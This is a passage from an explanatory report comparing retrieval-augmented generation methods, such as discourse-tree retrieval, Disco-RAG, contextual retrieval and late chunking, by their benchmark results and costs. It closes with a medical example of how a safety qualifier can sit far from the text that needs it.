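With GPT-4.1-mini, 200 words from the tree did exactly as well as 300 words from plain chunks. With DeepSeek-v3, the stronger model on this test, 300 words from plain chunks beat 200 from the tree, and 400 from plain chunks slightly beat 300 from the tree. Using the tree therefore helped at most about as much as adding 100 words of plain chunks. The texts in QuALITY average about 5,000 words, so either model could have read them whole, but the main comparison doesn't test this.

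Disco-RAG, which gives the discourse structure to the generator, has a much larger advantage. Liu and colleagues compared it with standard RAG and with giving Llama-3.3-70B all the material for each question in the Loong benchmark:

| Material per question (tokens) | All the material | Standard RAG | Disco-RAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000–50,000 | 59.54 | 62.78 | 71.00 |
| 50,000–100,000 | 48.24 | 53.77 | 63.61 |
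| 100,000–200,000 | 42.27 | 45.77 | 58.86 |
| 200,000–250,000 | 32.21 | 35.61 | 54.62 |

Larger chunks would not have brought standard RAG level with Disco-RAG. Standard RAG did best with 256-token chunks and got worse when the chunks were larger or when it was given more than ten chunks. Disco-RAG uses more than twice as many tokens, but using the extra tokens for more plain text would probably not have helped this model.

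The comparison with full reading is less convincing. Llama-3.3-70B has a window of about 128,000 tokens, so the material in the last row could not fit. In the shortest group, where everything fits, full reading scored higher than Disco-RAG on questions that require chained reasoning (70.31 against 68.30) but lower on the other three types. A model with a million-token window might well change the result, but no one seems to have published a test of one.

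No published study seems to compare a discourse parser with contextual retrieval, late chunking, stand-alone rewriting or a check like CARE, either. The table therefore shows what each method could do and what researchers have measured, not how well the methods perform against each other.

| Method | Where it could save a qualifier | Parser? | Main cost | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
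| Overlapping chunks | Retrieval, if the qualifier is close | No | Slightly larger index | Retrieval, answer quality |
| Whole document | Retrieval | No | Many more tokens per question | Answer quality |
| Contextual retrieval | Retrieval, and generation if the description includes the qualifier | No | About $1 per million document tokens, once | Retrieval; answer quality in a small test |
| Late chunking | Retrieval, indirectly | No | Embedding model with a long window | Retrieval; answer quality in a small test |
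| Stand-alone rewriting | Retrieval and generation | No | Hours of processing, once | Retrieval, answer quality |
| CARE | After generation | No | Up to $0.87 per document for the longest collection, plus review | Omissions |
| Highlight & Summarize | None directly; limits the user's influence on the answer | No | Extra model calls per question | Answer quality, resistance to attacks |
| Discourse-tree retrieval | Retrieval | Yes | Parsing and summarizing every document | Retrieval, answer quality |
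| Disco-RAG | Generation | Yes, a prompted model | About 2.2 times the tokens, plus parsing | Answer quality, including faithfulness |

### Qualifiers far from the fragment

Explicit relations could help most when a qualifier is far from the fragment and resembles neither it nor the question. Even then, a simpler method often works, which is to retrieve a promising chunk and then load the whole document it came from. Ten documents of 5,000 words each take roughly 67,000 tokens, about 26 times as many as ten 256-token chunks, but they fit easily in a current model's context window.

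A discourse parser is more likely to be useful for documents too long to load for every question, such as a building code or the full set of manuals for an aircraft. Contextual retrieval is also harder for these documents, because the model that describes each chunk has to read the whole document as well. A discourse tree could link a step to an exception hundreds of pages away, and a program could then always return the exception with the step. But parsers do poorly on spans of even a few dozen discourse units, and a chapter is far longer. For technical documents, numbered headings and printed cross-references are probably a better starting point.

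Some distant qualifiers have no textual link for a parser to find. Clegg and colleagues describe patients who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. High levels of oxygen during an anesthetic can cause severe lung damage in these patients, even years later. The old treatment may be a single line deep in the record, and a plan for a new operation may not mention it. The danger comes from how the drug and oxygen interact, so even a correct discourse tree of the record might not connect that line to the plan. CARE could flag the line if its model recognized the treatment as essential, and a model that read the whole record might make the connection. Both would need medical knowledge that isn't in the record.
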